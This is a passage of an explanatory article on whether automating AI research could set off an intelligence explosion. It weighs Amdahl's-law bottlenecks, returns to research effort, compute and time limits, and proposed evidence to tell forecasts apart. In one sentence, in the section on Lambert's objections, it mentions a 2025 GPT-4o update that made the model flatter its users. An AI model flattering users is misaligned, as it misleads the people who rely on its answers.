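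In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Clark and 18 others are more open to rapid change. They think AI research may be automated before most other work, partly because it is mostly digital and has "many clear measures of success", and because the labs have a strong commercial motive and unmatched data on their own work. They calculate that if the recent three-month doubling time continues, agents will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they call such extrapolations tentative.

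Amdahl's law, from computer design, helps to show what they disagree about. It is the general form of the earlier calculation of how waiting for experiments limits the gain from faster thinking:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that became faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. In Kapoor and Narayanan's example, s = 100, so the result depends almost entirely on p.

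| Share of research that becomes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

If agents can speed up only the half of research that is easy to check, the pace of progress at most doubles, however fast the agents become. A tenfold speed-up would require them to handle 91% of the work. The September paper argues that the share of work agents can handle need not stay fixed, since better agents may take over tasks that were once hard to automate. It cites a model in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but acknowledges that there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult.

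If the share reached 100%, the strength of recursive self-improvement would determine the pace instead. The paper measures this with r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then rises faster than the automated workforce grows. From estimates of r that average about 1.4, the paper calculates that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

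The value of r is very uncertain. Its central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the areas extend below 1. The underlying data count only researchers who have published papers in each area. A forecast about model improvement therefore depends partly on publication records, which omit lab employees who never publish.

The compute needed for the check could also change as models grow. The September paper says the limited data available suggest that software progress alone can't produce an explosion if research experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. An agent would then have too few chips to test its many ideas. If gains on small models reliably predict gains on large ones, the check will still need little compute. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote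 the paper, had called limited compute the strongest objection to a software-driven explosion.

Time is a similar limit, because the largest training runs can take three months or more. Only five such runs would fit one after another between October 2026 and March 2028. Labs can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model through post-training, but according to the paper, it is unclear how far this can go.

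### Lambert's objections and a reply

Lambert's main objection is that the measurable parts of research, such as reducing the loss and using chips more efficiently, are not the limiting factor in training. He accepts that these are fairly well suited to automation. He says researchers examine data, build intuitions and sometimes start a large run on little more than a feeling, and he doubts that an agent optimizing a narrow score would have decided to train GPT-3.

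Lambert's examples come from post-training. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small dataset for teaching models to follow instructions also improved the models' performance in mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, not the kind of improvement an agent could reach by optimizing for a score. But an agent that tested every dataset on a wide range of benchmarks might well have noticed the same gain, so this example is weaker than he suggests. His other example, a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users, is stronger because the difficulty was noticing a change in the model's manner, which automated evaluations can miss.

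Greenblatt replies that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. It assumes that superhuman coders would make research only about five times faster, and that people working without AI would need about five years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. With the speed-up, that work would take one year. Greenblatt himself expects coders to make research about three times faster, so the same work would take 20 months. If research became only 1.5 times faster and the work needed ten years without AI, it would take almost seven years. Both sides could therefore agree on the milestones and on how research works, and still disagree by more than five years.

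Lambert also predicted that AI progress would show no obvious acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against that, at least for one company and for well-defined tasks. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi, so METR's figure of about 2 surprised people on both sides. But Lambert could reply that METR's index consists largely of the narrow signals he had described, which agents were always likely to improve on first.

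### Evidence that could separate the views

People with strong views about AI progress often have an explanation for contrary evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Optimists could blame the software tools if agents struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, and sceptics could respond to agents automating more tasks by saying that those tasks had been unusually easy to describe and assess.

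Toner and colleagues outline four ways automation could develop. In an explosion, agents take over more and more tasks and each gain speeds up the next. In a fizzle, agents take over the work but their discoveries are too small to sustain the acceleration. In the Amdahl's law case, agents remain unable to do some tasks, which slows the rest of the work. In the report's "expanding pie" case, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. All four could look alike at first, since each begins with agents completing more tasks.

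Tests of harder work would help to tell them apart. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Autoresearch benchmarks now cover part of the third level, because they have agents look for their own ways to lower a model's loss. Nobody has a comparable test of whether an agent can choose a lab's research priorities. Useful evidence about the top levels may appear only shortly before full automation, so the report suggests tracking how long agents take to move from each level to the next.

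A lab's own records could also help. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship, and the ratio of compute spent on experiments designed mainly by AI to compute spent on those designed mainly by people. If agents completed far more tasks while both measures stayed low, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view. If both rose, and models trained with the agents' ideas improved faster without extra chips or staff, it would be hard to argue that agents were useful only for narrow optimisation. To check whether the range of research tasks is expanding, a lab could record which tasks its researchers do that didn't exist a year earlier, and how long agents take to learn them.

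Lambert proposes a simpler sign, whether labs give research priority over serving customers when they allocate compute. He argues that a lab would do this if slightly more compute could bring extremely rapid progress. In 2025 he saw compute shifting towards customers, and took this as evidence against an explosion. The sign is ambiguous, though, because a lab that expects an explosion may still need customers' money to buy chips.
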